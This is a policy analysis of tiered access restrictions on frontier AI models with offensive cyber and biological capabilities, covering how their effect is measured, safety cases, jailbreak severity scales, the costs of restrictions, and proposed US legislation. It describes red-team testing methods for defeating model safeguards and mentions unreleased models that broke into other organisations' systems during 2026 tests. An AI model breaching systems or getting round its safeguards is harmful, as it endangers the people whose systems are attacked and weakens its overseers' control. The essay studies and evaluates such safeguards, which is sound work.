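The researchers would need about eleven years of data before the restriction and eleven after it. If the restriction reduced attacks by only a tenth, from 4 to 3.6 a year, they would need about 370 years of data before and 370 after. Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Mythos 5.2 in November, so the models, the attackers and the restriction would have changed many times before even the shorter set of data was complete.

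Both figures are optimistic because attacks aren't independent. One exploit can hit dozens of companies in the same week, so yearly totals vary more than the formula assumes.

Effects on more common events can be measured sooner. If minor break-ins fell from 400 a year to 200, the same test would need about six weeks of data from before the restriction and six weeks from after it. But different people may carry out minor break-ins and severe attacks, so a restriction that discourages amateurs could leave the worst attackers unaffected. For biological attacks, there may be no suitable minor event to count.

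### Arguing that a deployment is safe

Developers can't wait eleven years before deciding whether to release a model, so some researchers recommend a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting, a definition that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* takes from a British defence standard. A developer can argue that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm, or that it has the ability but safeguards such as an access restriction keep the risk low enough.

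The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* gives developers a procedure for gathering the evidence. They first state what the safeguards must prevent, ideally naming the attackers they have in mind and any assumptions. They then list three kinds of safeguard: system safeguards stop someone who has access from getting harmful help, access safeguards keep dangerous people from getting access, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working. Next they document evidence such as the results of simulated attacks, some of it produced or checked by outsiders, and plan regular reassessments. Finally they decide whether all this is enough, and the institute encourages them to share their reasoning with outside reviewers and publish a redacted version.

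The procedure doesn't specify how strong the evidence has to be. Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI, fill this gap with a worked example for an imaginary developer. The example's central claim is that the model, with its safeguards, adds no more than a stated amount of expected harm. The attackers it considers have little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and they spend more than two weeks on an attempt.

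The developer first asks experts to write requests that such an attacker would need answered. Testers then try to get the guarded model to answer them, and the developer records how many answers they obtain and how long it takes. The testers earn a bonus for breaking the safeguards and own no shares in the company, so they have a reason to try hard. They would spend little time looking for jailbreaks if the developer kept banning their accounts, so it leaves the accounts open, tells the testers when it would have banned them, and adds the time that the identity-check team needed to get back in. As AISI explains, testing all the safeguards at once is often impractical, so the developer tests some of them separately and combines the results.

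The next step is to convert time into risk. Suppose an attacker gets through *Q* requests a day with an unguarded model, and needs an extra *E*(*r*) days to get *r* requests past the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues assume that the safeguards only slow the attacker down, so that

chance of success after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days with the guarded model = chance of success after *r*/*Q* days with the unguarded model

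For example, suppose an attacker needs 60 answers, gets one a day from a model without safeguards, and then has a 5% chance of success. If getting past the safeguards takes another 40 days, the attacker reaches the same 5% chance after 100 days. The expected number of successes then depends on how many people persist for that long. Suppose 200 people try, and half would keep going for 60 days but only a fifth for 100 days. If nobody can succeed sooner, the expected number of successes is 5 without the safeguards and 2 with them.

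This is more realistic than assuming that safeguards block a fixed share of people, because most safeguards delay people and some of those delayed quit. But the safety case measures something different from the harm-averted formula. Clymer and colleagues subtract the risk that would exist if nobody deployed the model, and check whether the remainder is below the limit. To find the harm that safeguards avert, a developer has to compare the model with and without them, and allow for people switching to substitutes. In the example, the safeguards avert 3 successes if nobody switches. If an unguarded substitute gives people a 4.5% chance of success after 60 days, and everyone who would keep trying that long can use it, there are 4.5 successes and the safeguards avert only 0.5. A model can therefore pass its safety case even though its safeguards avert almost no harm, because people could already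 do similar harm without it.

The case also covers what happens when safeguards fail after release. The developer keeps testing and promises to bring the risk back under the limit within a month, by cutting off access if necessary. Clymer and colleagues simulated a jailbreak that suddenly appeared and defeated every safeguard. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the limit because the attackers still had a lot of work to do, so a response within one month was fast enough. They call the one-month figure arbitrary. A month would be far too slow for an attack that needs only a few answers and a few days. Many cyberattacks fit that description better than making a pathogen does.

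The paper describes the calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Many of those inputs are expert opinions, including the number of attempts and the number of people willing to persist. The argument also assumes that the AI model adds danger only by helping novices. This assumption is especially doubtful because Anthropic has said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A developer of such a model would need a separate argument about skilled attackers, who may know how to evade safeguards quickly.

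The main advantage of a safety case is that the developer has to write down its assumptions, so an outsider who disagrees can say which number is wrong and recalculate the result. That works only if the developer states a limit, and few do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria. The median score was 18% and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without a measurable condition. The study scored written commitments, so a company might do better or worse in practice. Policies have since become fuller, but *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) found in July that they still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and truly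 independent audits.

### Rating a single jailbreak

In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic had no agreed way to describe how serious Amazon's finding about Fable 5 was. On 30 June, as the export controls ended, Anthropic proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including weaker models.
- Breadth: how many different offensive tasks the same technique works on.
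- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

In July Anthropic published a fuller draft called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, with levels from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). If the capability gain is zero, the level is CJS-0, however broad, easy and well known the technique is. Otherwise, the assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level, and can then raise it but not lower it. For example, a narrow jailbreak might deserve a higher level if it exposed a new critical flaw in very widely used software.

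That last rule corresponds to the gap between *p*ᵣ and *p*ₛ. When the gap is zero, the harm averted is zero, whatever the other terms in the formula are. Each level of the scale is meant to be several times more serious than the one below, so adding the scores works roughly like multiplying the quantities behind them, as the formula does. Adding logarithms works the same way, but a logarithm can't represent zero, which is a good reason to have a separate rule for it.

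Anthropic illustrates the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell just before its disclosure would have been serious, because no other tool could. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw, even though the model's behaviour would be the same.

The choice of comparison therefore largely determines the rating. By Anthropic's account of Amazon's finding, the capability gain would be at or near zero, while officials who thought the technique unlocked much more would presumably have rated the gain higher. If the developer chooses the targets and the comparison models, it largely determines its own product's rating.

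Outsiders also need a way to report what they find. Anthropic opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 that lets researchers publish their findings once they agree the timing with the company. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes the programme as unusually transparent, but notes that it pays nothing and doesn't cover biological or chemical jailbreaks, and that most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

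In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security workers use for software flaws. The proposed system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of use, as Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. A shared scale would let a government say in advance the level at which it would intervene. The scale can't measure the effect of a whole restriction, because it leaves out the number of attackers and the harm each would do. The number of serious jailbreaks a company reports also depends on how hard people have looked for them.

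### What a programme should publish from its first day

Most of these methods need a record of how things stood at the beginning, and nobody can reconstruct it later. Once a programme has been running for a year, it is too late to find out what applicants could do before they joined or how good the substitutes were at the time. A company that runs an access programme should therefore publish the following for each tier, from the first day and then every three months:

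- Applications, approvals, rejections and successful appeals, with the typical waiting time, split between individuals and organisations.
- The number of authorised test applications, how much preparation went into them, how many got in, and how long monitoring took to catch the ones that did.
- Confirmed misuse by approved users, and accounts revoked for other reasons, such as a lapsed security setting.
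- The time and money that testers spent on defeating the safeguards, including the tests that failed.
- The scores of the restricted model, the public version and the best open-weight substitute on the same private tests.
- The share of a fixed set of harmless requests that the safeguards block.
- The number of serious flaws that approved users found, reported and fixed, with dates.
- The date of every change to the classifiers, the vetting criteria or the way the company counts misuse.

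The last item is easy to overlook, but it is needed to tell whether a rise in bans came from more attackers or a more sensitive detector. The substitutes' scores matter most because they show how quickly the restriction is losing its effect.

Some details would help attackers, so a company shouldn't publish its private test questions, or reveal which false identities passed its checks before it has fixed the weakness. It could give those details to an independent auditor straight away and delay publishing them. Keeping the evaluation method secret is harder to defend. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the White House has decided not to release its framework for evaluating frontier AI capabilities. Without the framework, outsiders can't check whether the government is testing for the right things.

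The company should also announce in advance which results would change the rules. Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing a measurable sign of risk with a measurable standard for safeguards, which the company must meet once the risk crosses a set threshold. A company might commit to keeping a model restricted only if its vetting stops at least 80% of well-prepared test applicants. It might also promise to review the restriction within 30 days if an open-weight model comes within one percentage point of the restricted model's success rate. The numbers would be debatable, but a company that chose them before seeing the results would find it harder to explain away a failure.

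## What do access restrictions cost, and who should decide?

An access restriction can burden people in ways that a count of attacks doesn't measure. A security tester may have to hand over a passport, lose a contract to an approved rival, or give up on an application, and is worse off even if nobody's network becomes less safe. These burdens fall mostly on people who never meant any harm, and the companies and officials who impose the restrictions bear few of them.

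### Who pays

When access is restricted, defenders and researchers lose a model's help with legitimate work. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios in June that the company had deliberately made Fable 5's safeguards conservative, so they might also divert some legitimate security work to a weaker model. Without figures on rejected applicants, outsiders can't estimate how much work those rejections prevent.

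Seeking access puts small organisations at a disadvantage even before a decision is made. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, Axios reported, and by early June Anthropic had admitted more than 200 companies and governments. Lobbying favours those with staff to spare. A written application is fairer, but it still takes up a larger share of a small organisation's time. A 20-hour application would take a quarter of a two-person consultancy's working week, but only 0.25% of the working week of a bank's 200 security staff.

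Approved firms gain an advantage over the rest. A hospital choosing between two security firms may pick the one with the stronger model, even if the other has better people. Anthropic also has a conflict of interest, because it sells its own security product, Claude Security, and decides which other security firms can use Mythos.

Whole countries can lose access too. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the June export controls showed America's allies they could lose a leading model overnight. RUSI expects such shocks to strengthen demand for "AI sovereignty", meaning models a country controls itself. British companies including BAE Systems have announced plans for a sovereign model, although RUSI doubts how independent such projects can be. Other countries may rely more on open-weight models, as Singapore's national programme already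 does by building on Alibaba's Qwen. If so, access restrictions, which are meant to keep dangerous skills under supervision, will have moved some users to unsupervised models.

Identity checks reduce privacy. They link an approved tester's name to questions that may reveal a client's unpatched flaws. If a person's passport scan and selfie leak, they cannot change their face the way they could change a password. Someone who investigates a government's spyware may reasonably refuse to take that risk.

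The public also loses outside scrutiny. RUSI reports that some security researchers don't know what kind of access a company has given them, or how far they can go in testing the model. Under the European Union's code of practice, AI developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate access", but the code doesn't define the term. The problem is worst when a company uses its strongest model only internally, because outsiders then can't test it. At least two of the models that broke into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026 had not been released.

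### Wider tiers, credits and appeals

Companies can reduce some of these burdens without abandoning restrictions. Anthropic did so in October, when it opened its lowest tier to individuals and set a two-day target for decisions. Free usage credits would help the volunteers who maintain open-source software. But Project Glasswing's early results suggest that there weren't enough volunteers to write patches, and credits don't pay for anyone's time.

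Appeals would help people whom a company wrongly rejects, but they could also let in malicious users. In the invented example of 10,000 applicants, the check rejected about 500 honest people and nine malicious ones. Suppose they all appeal to a second reviewer, who admits 80% of the honest applicants and 10% of the malicious ones. About 400 more honest people get access, along with an average of 0.9 malicious ones. The appeals are therefore worthwhile unless the harm from one malicious user exceeds the benefit from about 440 honest ones.

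If access is worth $10,000 to each honest user, the break-even point is about $4.4 million of harm. A petty thief would do far less harm than that, a professional extortionist might do more, and someone planning a pandemic would do vastly more. Generous appeals therefore make more sense for hacking than for work with pathogens. The calculation should count only the harm that a malicious user couldn't have done with a substitute, so the case for appeals gets stronger as open-weight models improve.

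### Power in fewer hands

The costs above fall on particular people and organisations. In *Locked Down* (2026), the policy writer Anton Leicht worries more about where a long series of restrictions leads. He expects governments to treat advanced AI as a threat to their control over the use of force, as they did tanks and missiles.

Leicht thinks this will happen through a series of reasonable questions. Officials will first ask whether people can strip the safeguards from open-weight models, then whether rivals can copy a hosted model through its API, whether a paying customer will find a jailbreak, and whether someone will steal the weights. Developers can answer only that these things are unlikely or would take time. That won't satisfy an intelligence official, so each answer leads to another restriction. Officials may drop the harshest version after protests, but some of it usually stays.

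The US government can exercise much of this control without a law. Leicht writes that it stopped Anthropic from expanding Project Glasswing and told OpenAI to delay its GPT-5.6 models, and that both companies complied. Under the voluntary framework, the NSA could delay a model just by taking longer over its tests.

Leicht argues that modern states have rarely failed to restrict access to a powerful technology. Encryption is perhaps the clearest exception, but he thinks AI is easier to control because it depends on large data centres, vulnerable investments and government goodwill. A government could also use the best models to watch for rivals, monitor the use of advanced chips and extend its own lead, which could make the concentration of power permanent.

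RUSI describes a similar process, which it calls securitisation, in which officials present an issue as an existential threat and a small group then makes decisions outside ordinary politics. RUSI accepts that tiered access can be reasonable, but mainly asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what an excluded person can do about it. It contrasts the American framework, whose threshold is classified, with the EU's AI Act, which states publicly when officials may demand access to a model. It also warns that a company negotiating alone with its government has little power to refuse, and that a standard shared by the whole industry would make it easier to do so.

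The security argument against this worry is that leaving dangerous capabilities unrestricted also threatens people's freedom. Patients suffer when a ransomware gang forces a hospital to cancel their operations, and a pandemic would bring emergency powers far harsher than an identity check. Leicht concedes much of this. He calls the case for government control "too good on the substance" to oppose directly, and expects malicious people to get highly capable models eventually. But he would accept a good deal more misuse in return for wider access.

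The further a restricted model is ahead of its best substitute, the more harm the restriction prevents and the more power it gives approved users over everyone else. If GLM-5.3 is nearly as good as Mythos 5.2 for a given task, restricting Mythos prevents little harm and gives approved users little power. Supporters therefore can't claim that a restriction is highly effective but hardly concentrates power. Substitutes currently lag by several months, which gives some protection against the permanent concentration of power Leicht describes. Restricting one skill instead of the whole model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5.2, also helps.

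Leicht proposes ways to divide the power he expects governments to take. He wants civilian agencies to keep a role alongside the intelligence services, Congress to legislate soon, and outside evaluators to become competent enough that officials can't claim to be the only experts. He also wants protection for whistleblowers and a body that investigates AI incidents as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes.

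### Developer, government or independent body

Three kinds of organisation could decide what to restrict and who gets access. The table gives a rough judgement of each.

| | Developer | Government | Independent body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Knows its model best | Knows most about hostile states | Strong on testing, weaker on attackers |
| Incentives | Wants sales and has rivals | Likely to fear blame for attacks more than lost uses | May depend on fees from the companies it tests |
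| Accountability | Mainly to owners and customers | To courts and voters, unless its reasons are secret | To whoever accredits it |
| Speed | Fast | Slow by ordinary rules, fast by emergency order | Depends on its staff |

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* argues that developers can decide quickly but without independent verification, while legal thresholds are authoritative but slow and coarse. It recommends that an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, make these decisions, and that a standards organisation publish common criteria for use across countries.

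Evaluators are hard to keep independent if the companies they evaluate choose and pay them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warned that under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would have required a yearly official report on whether evaluators were still independent of the AI industry, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026).

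The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal that would require CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to evaluate models before release, but would let developers go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. Under such a rule, the number of models tested before release depends on the agency's capacity. For example, if it can test 16 models a year and companies release 24, a third will be released without a completed evaluation.

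The decisions can be divided among several organisations. Developers are best placed to process thousands of individual applications for access, because they can see how their customers use the model. An independent body is better placed to test whether the vetting and safeguards work. A government acting under a published law should choose which capabilities to restrict, because that choice affects people who are not customers of any AI company. Appeals should go to someone who doesn't profit from the result.

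### A tier for every model

MAIAM shows what wider public control over access could look like. It would sort AI systems into three tiers:

- AI for Learning: systems of limited capability, which anyone could download and use anonymously.
- AI for Exploration: more capable systems for research and business, with identity checks and records of use that become stricter as capability rises.
- Full-Scale Frontier AI: the most capable systems, which only vetted organisations could use, through an interface that lets the operator revoke access.

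Auditors would get access to both of the upper tiers, which answers part of the worry about scrutiny. Four indicators determine a system's tier: its capability (*C*), its autonomy (*A*), how serious the consequences are in its field (*D*), and its declared purpose and demonstrated safety (*S*). The system goes into the highest tier that any one of them indicates:

*T* = max(*T*_C, *T*_A, *T*_D, *T*_S)

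A company therefore couldn't avoid the top tier by describing a powerful hacking model as a teaching aid. But taking the maximum also makes over-restriction more likely. If each indicator had an independent 5% chance of wrongly putting a harmless system in the top tier, the system would have a 19% chance of ending up there.

The rule also applies to whole systems, so one dangerous skill could restrict all of a system's harmless uses. Anthropic's division between Fable and Mythos is less burdensome, as long as the safeguards on Fable hold. MAIAM acknowledges that its tiers would concentrate capability in fewer hands, that weights leak, and that some developers would publish theirs anyway.

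### What American law allows

The US Constitution's limits on restricting speech apply to the government and don't normally stop a private company from choosing its customers. A researcher whom OpenAI rejects therefore can't usually claim that the company violated their right to free speech. The limits matter once the government decides which models a developer may release.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines the legal risks of requiring government approval to release a model. It argues that the First Amendment's protection of free speech probably doesn't cover model weights, because they instruct a machine and don't communicate ideas between people, but probably does cover text that people create with a model. The Supreme Court has not ruled on either question.

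If the First Amendment applies, an approval scheme would be a prior restraint, a limit on speech before it happens. Mark and Scher say such a scheme needs four safeguards: clear standards, prompt decisions, court review, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. If the current voluntary framework became compulsory, a classified threshold would be hard to reconcile with the need for clear standards.

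A rule aimed at particular content faces a stricter test. A ban on answers that explain how to make a biological weapon would probably have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Mark and Scher think this ban could meet that test. They cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government stop a charity from training designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, because the training could indirectly support violence. A ban on all questions about viruses would be much harder to defend.

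Administrative law is the larger obstacle. The Supreme Court expects clear authority from Congress before an agency regulates a matter of great economic or political importance, and Mark and Scher conclude that no agency has such authority over the release of AI models. Sponsors of a bill requiring a way to shut AI systems down made a similar point, saying that in June the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" (Office of Rep. Lieu).

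Even with authority, an agency would struggle to keep up with new models. Before a major rule takes effect, White House budget officials can spend up to 90 days reviewing the proposal and another 90 reviewing the final version, and the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment in between. If both reviews take the full 90 days, the process lasts 210 to 240 days, not counting the time needed to draft the rule and answer the comments. GLM-5.3 appeared a little over four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so a restriction could be obsolete before it took effect.

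Mark and Scher recommend that Congress exempt AI approval rules from these steps. That would also remove one of the few chances excluded users have to object. Congress could instead let an emergency rule take effect at once, require the agency to collect comments afterwards, and make the rule expire unless the agency answers them.

Equal protection, the principle that the government must treat similar people alike, is a weaker limit. A village once demanded a 33-foot strip of land from a homeowner before connecting her water, but only 15 feet from her neighbours. The Supreme Court held that a person singled out without a rational basis could sue. Mark and Scher think a developer is unlikely to win such a case if the regulator applies clear standards and documents its reasons.

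Due process adds a right to notice and a hearing before an impartial decision-maker. In an emergency, the government can act before holding a hearing, as it does when it seizes diseased food. A regulator could therefore suspend a dangerous model immediately, but the suspension would be more likely to survive a legal challenge if the regulator offered a prompt hearing afterwards.

### Four proposals for Congress

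By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious plans to regulate advanced AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A fourth came from Anthropic, which had circulated a draft privately until Politico published it in October, but none of the four is law.

| Proposal | Before release | Power to block |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Outside evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | The government could block dangerous models |
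| MONITOR Act | Government approval | The government could refuse approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Tests by government evaluators against government standards | The Commerce Secretary could block a release |
| Anthropic's draft | No approval, but periodic outside evaluation | Commerce would have to persuade a federal court |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model, including one used only inside a company, after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the bill otherwise left developers to decide whether to release seriously dangerous models.

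The SAFE AI Act would also cover models that companies use only internally. Its emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not start for 18 months. If open-weight models keep improving at their current pace, they could match the best closed models of December 2026 in a fraction of that time.

Anthropic's draft sets the highest bar for blocking a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A judge would owe no deference to the Commerce Department or the outside evaluators, according to Hashim's *Anthropic’s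 weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026). The judge would have to consider the harm of blocking the model, but the draft doesn't mention the harm of leaving it available.

After June, Anthropic has good reason to want a judge to review the Commerce Department's decisions. Its draft also puts the burden on the government, as Mark and Scher recommend. But a cyberattack may take hours, and a detailed case in federal court would probably take longer.

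The proposals differ most in how they treat a model when nobody knows whether it is dangerous. The MONITOR Act would delay its release, while Anthropic's draft would allow it to go on sale. Delay is the better default for models with published weights, but for a hosted model, the power to suspend access quickly may be enough.

All four proposals concern what a developer may do with a model. A power to block releases wouldn't help a security researcher whom Anthropic or OpenAI has denied access, so excluded users would still depend on the companies' own procedures.

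### Six tests for a restriction

A justified restriction should pass six tests:

- Named risk: it identifies the harm and the people who might cause it.
- Plausible effect: those people would find the harm significantly more difficult without the model.
- No less burdensome alternative: a narrower filter, faster patching or a safer product wouldn't do as well.
- Published criteria: applicants can find out what they must show.
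- Route of appeal: someone other than the original reviewer can correct a mistake.
- End date: the restriction lapses unless the organisation behind it justifies it again.

The table applies them to the two companies' cybersecurity programmes and the government's voluntary framework.

| Test | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | White House framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
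| Plausible effect | For some months | For some months | For some months |
| No less burdensome alternative | Partly | Partly | Unclear |
| Published criteria | Partly | Mostly | No |
| Route of appeal | Weak | Weak | None published |
| End date | No | No | 30 days for each early review |

All three restrictions address misuse of hacking skills but can delay attackers only until a good open-weight substitute appears. The companies partly meet the criterion on alternatives because professional testers need capabilities that a finished patch can't provide, but Anthropic's public classifiers also interrupt routine debugging. Anthropic publishes detailed evidence requirements for each tier. OpenAI lists the factors it considers but doesn't let its support staff explain the checks behind a refusal.

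Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers a convincing appeals process. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, which helps if the first application lacked a document but not if the reviewer applied the wrong standard. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a decision. Either company could fix this cheaply by sending disputed cases to an outside panel.

The White House framework is the least open of the three, but it is the only one with a time limit. The government gets early access to a model for at most 30 days. Neither company has announced an end date for its restrictions. An end date wouldn't force a company to release a dangerous capability, because the company could renew the restriction by publishing new evidence that attackers still lack a comparable model. Without an end date, the company decides for itself when to end a programme that brings it customers and influence.
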